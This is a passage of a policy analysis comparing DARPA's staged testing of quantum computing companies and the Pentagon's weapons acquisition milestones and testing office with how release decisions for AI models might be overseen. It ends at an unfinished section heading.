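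Companies could still end up competing with each other if funding runs short. DARPA is interested in every viable approach "for which there is available funding", and Altepeter worried in early 2025 that he might not be able to afford every company that qualified. The standard also isn't entirely fixed, since reviewers have to decide what a good design looks like at each stage.

### The companies so far

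The pilot, US2QC, began with Microsoft, PsiQuantum and Atom Computing, which DARPA chose in January 2023 to present design concepts (DARPA, 2023). DARPA planned four phases over five years (Bennet, 2023). QC82, a startup working with light, joined later that year. In December, DARPA announced that only Microsoft and PsiQuantum would go on to the next phase, which dealt with designs for fault-tolerant prototypes (DARPA, *Utility-Scale Quantum Program Advances Toward Prototyping*, 2023).

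More than 50 experts examined the two companies' designs and research plans before DARPA selected both for the final phase in February 2025 (DARPA 2025). That phase has the same technical goals as QBI's Stage C, so DARPA counts the two companies as being in Stage C although they never went through Stages A and B. Their head start came from joining the earlier program, so it isn't evidence that their hardware was ahead of IBM's or Quantinuum's.

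Published counts of the companies that entered QBI's Stage A range from 15 to "nearly 20", mainly because DARPA announced names before it had signed all the contracts. It had chosen 18 companies but named only 15 on April 3, 2025. DatacenterDynamics's headline and Edwards's article 18 months later both gave the count as 15. DARPA added QuEra on April 29, bringing the total to 16, and two more companies were still negotiating.

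Google joined Stage A in September 2025. By March 2026, DARPA said it had evaluated 20 companies. The total would be 20 if DARPA counted the original 18, including Google as one of the two late signers, plus Microsoft and PsiQuantum. The French company Quandela joined in May 2026, and DARPA now says the total is "over 20".

Eleven companies had advanced to Stage B by November 2025. On October 7, 2026, DARPA announced that four of these, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ, had entered Stage C. DARPA's list of active companies from the following day gives this picture:

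| Position on October 8, 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Stage C | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |
| Stage B | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| Stage A | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| Entered Stage A in 2025, no longer listed | Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics, Rigetti |
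| Left during US2QC and did not return | QC82 |

DARPA removes a company from the list when it completes a stage and puts it back only when it has a contract for the next one, so the five companies no longer listed have not necessarily failed. Two of the five changed owners in 2025, when IonQ bought Oxford Ionics and Google bought Atlantic Quantum. Stages can also run longer than scheduled, and Google was still in the six-month Stage A after 13 months.

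### Atom Computing's second attempt

Atom Computing is the only company that DARPA has dropped, readmitted and then promoted to the final stage. It was also the company in US2QC with a working quantum computer to show. In October 2023, while DARPA was evaluating its design, Atom Computing announced an array with 1,225 places for atoms and 1,180 qubits, one of the largest qubit counts anyone had reached. DARPA dropped it anyway and kept two companies that had not publicly shown a logical qubit on their own hardware.

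DARPA has not made its full reasons public. The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*, infers that the testers saw no faster-than-expected path to a useful machine that was also truly "underexplored", a requirement reflected in the pilot's name. Several other groups were already working on neutral atoms by then. Whether or not Ivezic is right, the decision fits DARPA's refusal to count qubits.

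DARPA told the companies it dropped from US2QC that they could apply to QBI, which was open to every kind of hardware. Atom Computing started again with an abstract and entered Stage A in April 2025, Stage B by November 2025, and Stage C in October 2026. It reached the final stage 20 months after Microsoft and PsiQuantum.

Both the company and the rules had changed by then. In November 2024, Microsoft and Atom Computing entangled 24 logical qubits on Atom Computing's hardware, which was much better evidence about error correction than a count of physical qubits. But QBI had also removed the requirement that an approach be underexplored, so the company might have passed with its 2023 design. Outsiders cannot tell which change mattered more without seeing the scores.

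The case shows how a second chance limits the damage from a wrong rejection. If DARPA was wrong to reject Atom Computing in 2023, the mistake only delayed the company's testing. DARPA still invites earlier applicants to return and asks those it rejected to describe their recent advances.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* that Microsoft will supply Atom Computing with error-correcting codes and help with algorithms during Stage C. Two of the six companies in the final stage will therefore rely partly on the same expertise, and a flaw in Microsoft's codes could hurt both.

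### From "unlikely" to "more likely than not"

DARPA's forecast went from "unlikely" in 2024, under Altepeter, to "likely" in March 2026, when Stoutimore was taking over from him. In October 2026, DARPA stated on its program page that at least one company was "more likely than not" to succeed by 2033. A more optimistic manager can't fully explain the change, because DARPA had already dropped the remark that success was unlikely from its November 2025 program announcement, before the handover.

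DARPA's explanation is that the obstacles differ between technologies and between companies. Suppose each of *n* companies has the same chance *p* of overcoming its own obstacles, and that one company's failure tells us nothing about the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of the six companies in Stage C has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% when *p* is about 11%. DARPA could therefore expect each company to fail and still expect at least one to succeed. An investor can infer much less about one company from its place in Stage C than the overall forecast seems to suggest.

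The calculation leaves out a risk that the companies share. All of their machines need valuable problems that ordinary computers cannot solve more cheaply. If *v* is the chance that enough such problems exist, the chance of at least one success becomes

*v* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

If *v* is 70%, each of the six would need about a 19% chance for the overall chance to reach 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, and DARPA has published no probabilities for individual companies. But adding more kinds of qubits does not reduce the shared risk, so the forecast depends heavily on DARPA's rough estimates of value.

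### Has the field improved, or are the early stages lenient?

Altepeter had not expected any company to reach Stage C, but two of the four in US2QC did. At least 11 of QBI's original 18 companies reached Stage B, and by October 2026 all 11 were either still in Stage B or had moved to Stage C. "We're definitely trying to eliminate companies," Altepeter told Breaking Defense in February 2025, when he was already worried that he had not eliminated enough.

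He thought the companies were better than he had expected, both in their technology and in their plans. There is independent evidence for this, since researchers were finding ways to do the same calculations with far fewer qubits, which brought useful machines closer even for companies whose hardware had not changed. DARPA had also already screened the Stage A companies through an abstract and an oral proposal, so a high pass rate may only mean that it had rejected the weak ones earlier.

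The design of the early stages also makes them easy to pass. In Stage A, a company needs a plausible concept, and it gets the testers' comments before it submits its final version. In Stage B, it needs a credible plan, but skilled engineers can write one for a machine that will never work, and the flaw may appear only when someone measures a prototype.

Some leniency is sensible when the next test is cheap. Suppose that identifying a company that will succeed is worth $1 billion to the government. DARPA should then spend $15 million on Stage B if the company's chance of success is above 1.5%, ignoring later costs, which it can still refuse to pay. Spending $300 million on Stage C would require a chance above 30%. The standard for entering each stage should therefore rise with the cost of that stage. This reasoning holds only because a pass leads to more testing. If a pass allowed an AI company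 to release a model, a lenient first test could cause immediate harm.

DARPA cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether the field is stronger or the test is easy. It could learn more by giving Stage A reviewers a concept report with a known fatal flaw, without telling them, and counting how many miss it. DARPA did something similar when it planted flaws in software for the AI Cyber Challenge. Without such a check, passing Stage A or B is best read as meaning only that a company's concept has not been ruled out.

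Companies describe their progress more favorably. IBM's research director said that entering Stage C "validates the strength" of the company's path, and IonQ's chief executive called it a "significant vote of confidence". Ivezic had objected to this kind of language two months earlier, writing that "being admitted to the exam is not the same as passing it" after Microsoft cited its place in Stage C to answer physicists who doubted its qubits.

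Other parts of the government are also committing money before DARPA finishes its tests, which they can do because a stage gate controls only the money of the agency that runs it. On October 8, 2026, the Pentagon announced a conditional loan commitment of about $150 million to support PsiQuantum's manufacturing and prototyping, while DARPA was still testing the company's design.

As of October 2026, no company had completed Stage C. Microsoft and PsiQuantum have been in it the longest and will finish in early 2028 if they take the nominal 36 months. Altepeter's pleasant surprise will look justified if most of the six companies pass Stage C, but if most fail, the early stages were probably too lenient.

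## What staged milestones have achieved in weapons programs

No company has finished the final stage of DARPA's quantum program, so nobody can yet compare the agency's early verdicts with what the companies went on to build. But the Pentagon has put major weapons through staged milestones for decades, and GAO has compared programs that did the recommended work before each decision with programs that skipped it.

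### Three milestones and nine levels of readiness

At Milestone A, officials let a program start maturing the new technology it needs. At Milestone B, they approve full development, in which contractors design the whole weapon and build prototypes. At Milestone C, they approve production at a low rate, and after operational testing they approve the full rate. Milestone B is the most important test of a contractor's promises, because that is when the Pentagon commits to a design, a budget and a delivery date.

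Officials grade each new technology on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. The table paraphrases the definitions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) and adds an invented example, a heat-seeking sensor for a missile.

| Level | What someone has shown | The missile sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle | A material reacts to infrared light |
| 2 | A possible use | Engineers sketch a sensor on paper |
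| 3 | The key function, by analysis and laboratory study | One detector picks up a heat source |
| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory | Detector, lens and processor work on a bench |
| 5 | Components working with realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment | The assembly tracks a simulated target |
| 6 | A representative prototype working in a relevant environment | A prototype tracks targets in a chamber that reproduces the heat and shaking of flight |
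| 7 | A near-final prototype working in an operational environment | The sensor tracks a real aircraft from a missile in flight |
| 8 | The final system passing its tests | The finished missile meets its specification |
| 9 | The final system succeeding in missions | Soldiers fire it under mission conditions |

Federal law generally bars a major program from entering full development until the official in charge certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment, which is level 6. The official must rely on an independent review and a technical risk assessment, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019). The sensor in the example would satisfy the law without having flown, but GAO recommends level 7.

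The levels depend partly on judgment, so people can disagree about them. In the Army's program to replace the Stinger missile, the program office judged some critical technologies to be less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials weren't certain why, but suggested the contractors might have read the definitions less strictly, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The Navy's hypersonic missile program lowered its own ratings after finding inconsistencies in its earlier reports, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2022).

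Programs must also decide which technologies are "critical", and a program that leaves a risky one off the list looks less risky than it is. When GAO asked 51 programs in 2019 how they defined the term, only 18 gave a definition with all three of the most common elements: that the weapon depends on the technology, that the technology is new, and that it poses a major technological risk.

### Who decides, and who can waive the rule

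An official called the milestone decision authority makes the decision at each milestone. Congress has moved most of this authority from the Secretary of Defense's office to the Army, Navy and Air Force, so the service that wants a weapon usually also decides whether it is ready.

The same official can waive the technology rule. As GAO described the law in 2019, the official could do so if the military could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives, but had to send Congress the reasons in writing. The waiver is sensible for a war or a sudden threat, and the written reasons leave a record, so Congress can ask questions if one service keeps needing waivers.

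Many programs have begun development without the recommended evidence. Of 38 programs that had begun development, GAO found that 24 had reached level 6 beforehand and nine had not. For the other five, the question did not apply or GAO had no information. Only three had reached level 7. The law also calls for a preliminary design review, in which engineers check that the basic design can meet the requirements, before development begins. Nineteen programs had held one in time and 17 had not. GAO didn't investigate the reasons, though it noted that some programs may have had waivers and some had started before Congress tightened the law in 2009. Passing Milestone B therefore doesn't guarantee that a weapon's technology had reached level 6.

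### Cost and schedule when the work came first

In 2018, GAO began testing whether programs that followed its advice kept closer to their budgets and schedules. It looked at eight practices, each tied to the start of development, the critical design review or the start of production. At the critical design review, engineers decide whether the detailed design is ready to use for building and testing prototypes.

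GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) gives the growth figures for both groups of programs. GAO's 2022 analysis covered 27 programs that began between fiscal years 2011 and 2021 and had either finished or passed all three points. It left out ships, which use different measures. The last column shows how many percentage points lower growth was for programs that followed each practice.

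| Practice | Unit cost growth with and without it, 2020 | Schedule growth with and without it, 2020 | Gap in cost and schedule growth, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before development | −13.1% and 33.6% | 11.6% and 46.3% | 36.4 and 31.7 |
| At least 90% of drawings released by the critical design review | 5.5% and 45.1% | 10.3% and 50.3% | 49 and 46.1 |
| Whole-system prototype tested by the critical design review | No significant result | 13.3% and 43.2% | 26.4 and 31.4 |

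On the 2020 figures, an aircraft that the Pentagon expected to buy for $100 million would have cost about $106 million if engineers had finished the drawings in time, and about $145 million if they had not.

The evidence for the level 6 rule itself is weaker. In the first two years, when GAO had only 15 and then 17 programs, demonstrating critical technologies in a relevant environment was one of three practices associated with significantly lower cost and schedule growth. It was not among the significant practices in 2020, 2021 or 2022. GAO said it had too little data to find significant results for some practices, so this doesn't show that mature technology is unimportant. But the practices with the best statistical support are finishing the design early and testing a whole prototype, which require more than getting components to work in a laboratory.

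In 2022, however, GAO found that programs that had tested their critical manufacturing processes on a pilot production line had longer delays than programs that hadn't, and it could not explain why. Perhaps programs that expect manufacturing problems are more likely to set up a pilot line.

### What the comparisons cannot prove

The same kind of explanation could account for some of the good results, because easier programs may also be more likely to be ready on time. Suppose ten programs upgrade existing aircraft and ten build new weapons. The upgrades go 10% over budget and the new weapons 50%, regardless of when engineers finish the drawings. Eight of the upgrades have early drawings because they start from an existing design, but only two of the new weapons do. The ten programs with early drawings then overrun by 18% on average and the other ten by 42%, even though early drawings saved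 no money.

Cost growth also depends on when a program makes its first estimate. Suppose two identical aircraft each end up costing $140 million. If one program estimates $100 million before its design review and the other estimates $130 million after its review, cost growth is 40% for the first program and about 8% for the second. An early review may therefore improve the forecast without making the weapon cheaper. The better forecast is still useful, because the government can refuse to buy an aircraft at $130 million.

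The sample is also small. Eight practices and two outcomes allow up to 16 comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of a false positive, GAO should expect nearly one. The three practices in the table remained significant in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2021 and 2022, but the sample grew by only three programs each year, from 21 to 24 to 27, so the later analyses mostly retested the same programs. The analysis also omits programs that officials canceled before production, so it can't detect the benefit if milestones help most by stopping hopeless weapons early.

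Tight budgets are a rival explanation. The Pentagon's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) describes research by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centers. The institute found a very strong correlation between high cost growth and tight budgets at the time programs set their baselines. A program competing for scarce money may promise a low price and skip early engineering work, in which case the shortage would cause both the skipped work and the later overrun.

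GAO has sometimes claimed more than its data supported. In 2019 it blamed rising costs in newer programs on their not following its practices consistently. Levine (2019), in *Annual Weapons Acquisition Assessment*, objected that GAO had given no evidence for this cause and that costs had not really grown. The Pentagon was spending more because it was buying more weapons, and after adjusting for quantity it had gained $3.9 billion in buying power. Levine still wanted GAO to keep checking programs against its practices, as an early warning of excessive risk. That seems right, because changing a drawing costs much less than changing a finished aircraft. This gives good reason to expect early work to help, though nobody can say how much of the 49-point gap it explains.

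### The F-35

The F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon, shows what can happen when production gets ahead of testing. When development began in 2001, some of its critical technologies were little more than laboratory demonstrators, well short of level 6. By 2019, according to GAO, its cost had grown 51% since the first full estimate and its entry into service had been delayed by 62 months.

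Production of the F-35 started in 2006. GAO (2025) reported that the original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, and that the aircraft will cost $250 billion more to acquire than first estimated. The Pentagon approved full-rate production that same month, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. All of them officially counted as low-rate production, which is supposed to provide aircraft for testing and get the factory ready.

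When testers found a fault, the F-35 program had to fix the aircraft already built as well as the design. In 2013, congressional auditors expected this rework to cost about $1.7 billion over ten years of production. That is less than 1% of the $250 billion, so rework alone does not explain why the F-35 became so expensive.

Building some aircraft before testing ends can be reasonable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that testing will reveal a fault that costs $8 million per aircraft to fix. If the factory has built 200 aircraft by then, the expected repair cost is 200 × 0.5 × $8 million = $800 million. Keeping the factory idle for three years at $300 million a year would cost $900 million, so early production is slightly cheaper. With 1,000 aircraft, the expected repair cost rises to $4 billion, and waiting is much cheaper. A program that overlaps testing and production therefore needs a limit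 on how many aircraft it builds before testing ends.

The Pentagon had a similar problem with an F-35 upgrade called Technology Refresh 3. In July 2023 it stopped accepting new F-35s because the upgrade's hardware and software were not working properly. It began accepting them again a year later, although they still weren't fully ready for combat. One reason was that more than 100 aircraft, worth about $9 billion, might otherwise have stayed parked at the contractor's site, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025). Each month of waiting added more parked aircraft and made it harder for officials to keep refusing them. Air Force officials later cited these deliveries as one reason readiness fell in 2025, when the share of aircraft able to carry out every mission was far below the service's 65% goal (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *GAO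 Report*).

### Twelve years to a first capability

Critics of the milestone system have a strong case that it is slow. The 12-year average time to deliver a first capability, across 79 programs, was two years longer than the average in 2019, and in July 2026 GAO put it at just over 12 years. The 2026 figure is optimistic because it leaves out six programs that had no new date for their first capability. The enemy and the available technology change during those years, but the requirements often stay as officials wrote them at the start, so a weapon can pass every test and still be obsolete when it arrives.

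Testers also find some faults late because of the order of the stages. The Pentagon has traditionally run its first full operational tests on aircraft or vehicles from low-rate production. By the time ordinary crews find that a weapon is hard to use, the contractor has finished the design and set up a factory.

Milestones also do not reliably stop bad programs early. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. GAO had warned in 2019 that developers were not incorporating users' feedback and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. The Navy began building its Constellation frigates before the design was stable, and after more than five years of development it cut the program from 20 ships to two.

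On November 7, 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered an overhaul of the whole acquisition system. He told the department to reduce test oversight, streamline test requirements, modernize test facilities and make its approach to testing more adaptable. The accompanying strategy calls for test plans that vary with the size and type of program.

The following month, GAO argued for more early testing in a report it had drafted before the order. It wants testers to help plan a program from the start and to test each version of the design as engineers improve it, with feedback from users throughout. Testers would combine developmental and operational testing where possible and use "digital twins", computer models that engineers update with data from the real system. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

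Both sides want faster delivery, but they disagree about what causes the delay. GAO compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because a test reveals trouble that a program already has. If a radar has a fault because its designers were too optimistic, canceling the test saves time only until a pilot finds the fault. Cutting oversight would save time where two offices check the same thing or a small program has to follow rules written for an aircraft carrier. GAO's figures don't separate these delays from the time engineers spend fixing faults, so they can't be used to determine how much time the November order will save.

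### The faster route

The Pentagon already had a way around many of the milestones. In a law for fiscal year 2016, Congress authorized the "middle tier of acquisition" for weapons that a program can prototype or put into service within five years. Middle-tier programs are generally exempt from the traditional acquisition process. They also do not legally count as major programs, whatever their cost, so the level 6 rule does not apply to them.

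The services soon made heavy use of it. GAO reviewed 13 large programs on this route in 2020, with a planned cost of $19.5 billion, and 23 in 2026, with a planned cost of at least $49 billion. Levine had noticed the shift in 2019, when six programs preparing for the traditional process switched to the faster one. He worried that GAO would stop checking the programs taking the biggest risks. GAO began including them the next year, after Congress told it to.

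Speed depended on how ready the technology was. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined joined the route with several immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies had reached at least level 7, was in full-rate production within five years. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines later moved to the traditional process, and now expects to deliver a first capability 14 years after it began. The F-15EX was always going to be easier because it derives from an existing fighter, so comparing the two programs isn't a fair test of the route. Still, an exemption from the level 6 rule didn't make immature technology develop any faster.

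The faster route may also let programs escape independent scrutiny. Staff at the Pentagon testing office feared that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. The office's work includes programs on the faster route, but it lost much of its staff in 2025, which limits how many programs it can examine and how closely. In June 2026, GAO reported that the office had 173 weapons programs on its oversight list.

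Someone can still stop a program at a milestone. The Air Force's Air-launched Rapid Response Weapon, a hypersonic missile, failed in two attempts at its first booster test and in another test soon afterwards. The Air Force still planned to start fielding it and asked for money to buy 12 missiles. Congress refused to pay for any and funded more testing instead. The Air Force and Congress had the same test evidence, but only Congress, which controlled the money, was willing to act on it.

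### What this means for AI models

An AI company that decides whether its own model is ready for release is in much the same position as a military service at Milestone B, because each wants the product and has already spent heavily on it. An outside tester can tell the company that a safeguard doesn't work, but the result won't stop a release unless the company, or someone with power over it, is prepared to lose money. If the decision stays with the company, the written waiver would be a useful rule to copy from weapons law. A company that released a model despite a failed test would have to tell the government why, and officials could see how often this happened.

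The decision should also come before customers depend on the model, because the pressure to give in grows with the number of people waiting, as with the parked F-35s. The government imposed its controls on Fable 5 only after customers had started using it. If the government had held the model back before launch, Anthropic would have lost sales, but no customer would have had to rebuild work that relied on it.

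Any faster route through testing needs as much attention as the main one. Suppose a law required outside tests for each "new frontier model" but exempted updates and models that a company uses only internally. Companies would have a reason to call a much stronger model an update, or to use it for their own research for months before anyone tested it. Some exemptions are necessary, since nobody wants a full review of every minor fix. But the exemption should depend on how the model's abilities and safeguards have changed, whatever the company calls it. The government should also count how many models use the exemption, because most of the Pentagon's costliest new weapons were using its faster route within about six years.

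## Who does the testing and what keeps them independent

Requiring outside tests works only if the testers are able to find flaws and free to report them. Such testers are hard to find, because people who understand a new technology well have often worked for the companies that make it, or hope to. For quantum computing, DARPA addressed this problem by borrowing scientists from government laboratories and research centers.

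### DARPA's borrowed experts

QBI's test team had about 200 experts in February 2025, according to Breaking Defense. They came from Energy Department laboratories such as Los Alamos, military laboratories such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, and government-funded research centers such as the one at Johns Hopkins. They kept their jobs there and spent 60 to 70% of their time on DARPA's quantum work, the equivalent of about 130 full-time testers.

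Altepeter said the team's size and cost roughly doubled at each stage. He later gave AFCEA a figure of 300. By April 2026, a 40-person Georgia Tech group was working with 13 other research organizations and more than 400 other outside experts, according to the university's *GTRI Supports Initiative to Assess Quantum Computing Efforts* (2026).

Keeping a regular job outside QBI protects a tester's judgment. Someone employed only by QBI would be out of work if every company failed, but a physicist with another job would still have a salary after concluding that a company's design cannot work.

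The home laboratories have interests too, though. Los Alamos has studied what it could do with a quantum computer, and laboratories with quantum groups are likely to get more research money when the government is optimistic about the field. Their staff have little reason to prefer IBM's machine to PsiQuantum's, but they may have some reason to believe that some company's machine will work. Such a bias would distort DARPA's forecast for the whole field more than its verdict on any one company.

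### The conflict rules

An organization may apply to QBI as both a tester and a performer, but it can serve as only one. DARPA told applicants in 2024 that it uses only testers who have "clearly established" that they have no conflicts of interest and are bound by agreements to protect companies' secrets. One applicant already worked with government laboratories and worried about losing those partners. DARPA answered that it would adjust the test team for each company to avoid conflicts. For example, a laboratory that does joint research with Diraq could stay out of Diraq's review and still examine IonQ.

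This screening has to cover rivals as well. A scientist who owns shares in IonQ should not review IonQ, but she could also gain from failing its rival Diraq. DARPA's answers allow for this, since the agency says it aims to avoid conflicts from "financial connections between various parties" and will decide case by case.

Private companies may join the test team if they can identify their conflicts of interest and protect the information of the contractors being tested. Phasecraft, an algorithms company that helps DARPA's testers, has rare skills but also stands to profit if quantum computers turn out to be useful.

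The rules are vaguer about people who change jobs. One applicant pointed out that over four and a half years some employees would probably move from companies to test organizations, or the other way. DARPA replied that it had "robust procedures" and would handle each case under the relevant laws. It did not mention a fixed waiting period. Without a waiting period, a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it, and a tester who takes a job there brings knowledge of its rivals' weaknesses.

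DARPA's program managers serve limited terms, which the agency sees as a way to keep challenging assumptions. The limits also stop one manager from spending a whole career defending an early verdict. But when Altepeter left in 2026, his successor was an insider, Micah Stoutimore, who had been his deputy since QBI began and had worked on the pilots that shaped its methods (DARPA). Limited terms also mean that every manager will soon need another job, and quantum companies are obvious employers.

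### Trying to prove the company wrong

Altepeter told applicants that his team would do its best to disprove their claims. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA 'quantum skeptic' challenges industry*, he said that when he reviewed earlier quantum proposals, he measured his success by how much money he saved taxpayers by rejecting bad ones. He added that almost everyone else in the field was "looking to get rich somehow", but that nobody would get rich on a government salary.

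A tester trying to confirm a claim can stop at the first good result, while one trying to disprove it has to look for conditions where it fails. If a company says its optical links lose little light, a skeptical tester will want to measure the worst link as well as the average one, and to repeat the measurements after a month of use.

DARPA's promise to argue for surviving companies elsewhere in the government makes the testing valuable to those companies, but it weakens the testers' skepticism over time. Once DARPA has vouched for a design to other agencies, a tester who finds a fatal flaw a year later embarrasses DARPA too. The program's size creates a similar problem. Altepeter said QBI could cost more than $1 billion over five years. He also said DARPA would spend nothing if no proposal was good enough, so a team that eliminated every company in Stage A would have ended its own program.

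QBI's funding arrangement is one of its better features. DARPA pays the testers, so a company cannot punish a bad report by withholding their fee. DARPA also pays part of the company's costs, up to a third in Stage B and half in Stage C. A company that drops out loses that funding, whereas a dissatisfied client of a private auditor can hire another one.

State funding can complicate the testers' independence. DARPA and Illinois agreed that each could contribute up to $140 million over five years, depending on results, to activities that support QBI and are connected to the state's Quantum Proving Ground. Illinois does not decide who passes, but it is an odd partner for a neutral test because it presumably wants quantum companies to succeed there. PsiQuantum is one of the companies with plans in Chicago.

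### The loan to PsiQuantum

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, a lender separate from DARPA, made PsiQuantum a conditional loan offer while DARPA was still testing the company. The loan builds on the office's "ongoing collaboration" with QBI, according to *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* (2026). DARPA describes its own checking as "unbiased third-party verification and validation".

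The loan was the latest of several federal commitments to the company. In July 2026, DARPA had signed a $125 million agreement with it, which Semafor's *PsiQuantum gets DARPA backing* (2026) called a "vote of confidence". *PsiQuantum's $125 Million DARPA Deal Buys Verification* (Ivezic, 2026) pointed out that the money pays for tests and design audits, and that PsiQuantum had yet to show a logical qubit in public. In September, the Commerce Department finalized an award of up to $100 million for PsiQuantum's research (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with PsiQuantum*, 2026). The three commitments total up to $375 million.

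The government also plans to become a part-owner of some of the companies it is testing. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine companies about $2 billion and take a minority stake in each, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*. Four of the nine (Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and PsiQuantum) are among the six companies in Stage C.

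The loan is arguably not a conflict of interest. The people who measure PsiQuantum's components do not run the lending office and earn nothing if the loan goes through. QBI exists partly to tell the rest of the government which companies are credible, so a lender that consults DARPA is using the program as intended. PsiQuantum must also meet financial, legal, technical and other requirements before it gets the money, and until then the lender benefits from hearing bad news.

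The Pentagon's incentives change when the loan closes. Finding a fatal flaw in the design before closing saves the Pentagon up to $150 million. After closing, the same flaw could cost it most of that sum, and officials would have to explain the loss to Congress. The testers' finances have not changed, but their superiors now have a reason to hope for a favorable result.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, already treats the two activities as one effort. It announced the loan and the four promotions to Stage C together, as about $350 million in support of American leadership in quantum computing (*Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives*). Because the Pentagon has promised leadership, it will find it awkward to report that a leading company's machine cannot work.

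The loan does not seem to break QBI's rules, but those rules cover only the testers and the companies, and the loan creates a conflict of interest one level above them. There is no public sign that this conflict has changed a test result. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by waiting for the main Stage C tests before closing the loan, or by writing down in advance which findings would stop the loan.

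Familiarity may threaten testers' independence as much as money does. DARPA's scientists work more or less inside PsiQuantum, and the company's chief scientific officer, Pete Shadbolt, calls them a "benevolent red team", meaning friendly attackers. They need to be close to see how the company makes its components. But people who spend three years solving problems alongside a company's engineers may start to want them to succeed. DARPA could ask reviewers who have never met the engineers to check the most important findings.

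### Why Congress created the Pentagon testing office

Weapons testers have faced these pressures for longer. Soldiers' M16 rifles malfunctioned in combat during the Vietnam War, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun the Army was developing around 1980, did badly in tests. These failures persuaded Congress that the military could not be left to judge its own purchases, and in 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent testing office, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

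The President appoints the office's director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, so a general who dislikes a finding cannot keep it from the people who vote on the weapon's budget. The law also bars a major program from going beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported on it. With few exceptions, it keeps the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test. If Lockheed Martin's engineers could tune a radar every morning of the test, the results would not show how well it works when military crews run it without them.

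The office cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a missile, even if the office's director reports that it misses its targets. The same is true of any other weapon. The office's influence depends on having enough experts to detect such failures and enough standing for others to listen.

### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports a cut from 126 civilian positions to 30. Other accounts say the office had 94 people before the order. The 126 are authorized civilian posts, including vacant ones, while the 94 are people working there, 82 civilians and 12 members of the military, as an official told Defense News in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. GAO found that 106 of the civilian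 posts were filled, 24 more than the official counted, perhaps because some people had left before the official's count.

The office later regained some posts. GAO gives these numbers for the units that survived:

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
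| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Of the 126 posts in May 2025, the other 37 were probably in units that the office abolished. Cyber testing has almost as many posts as before, but the group that watches the Army's tanks, guns and vehicles has about a quarter of its former posts.

The office also dropped many weapons from its oversight list, which fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some accounts mistakenly describe 90 removals from a list of 173, which is the number that remained. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 99 removals in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. One of them was the Army's new rifle, although a faulty rifle was among the reasons Congress created the office.

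Some programs were removed for reasons other than the cuts. They had finished testing, merged or been canceled, or the office had decided it no longer needed to monitor them. But the list had held between 237 and 266 programs for the previous four years, so a drop of 92 in one year is hard to explain as routine turnover.

Even with the shorter list, each employee has more to do. The office had about two programs per civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it and almost four by January 2026. The "action officers" who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. The order also stopped a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the office's test data, and the staff lost access to the data for about two months.

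The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service, and ranked roughly with two-star generals. The office gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers, who also kept their existing jobs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers have less standing than the deputy directors had to insist that an admiral repeat an expensive test.

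### Hegseth's reasons and the replies

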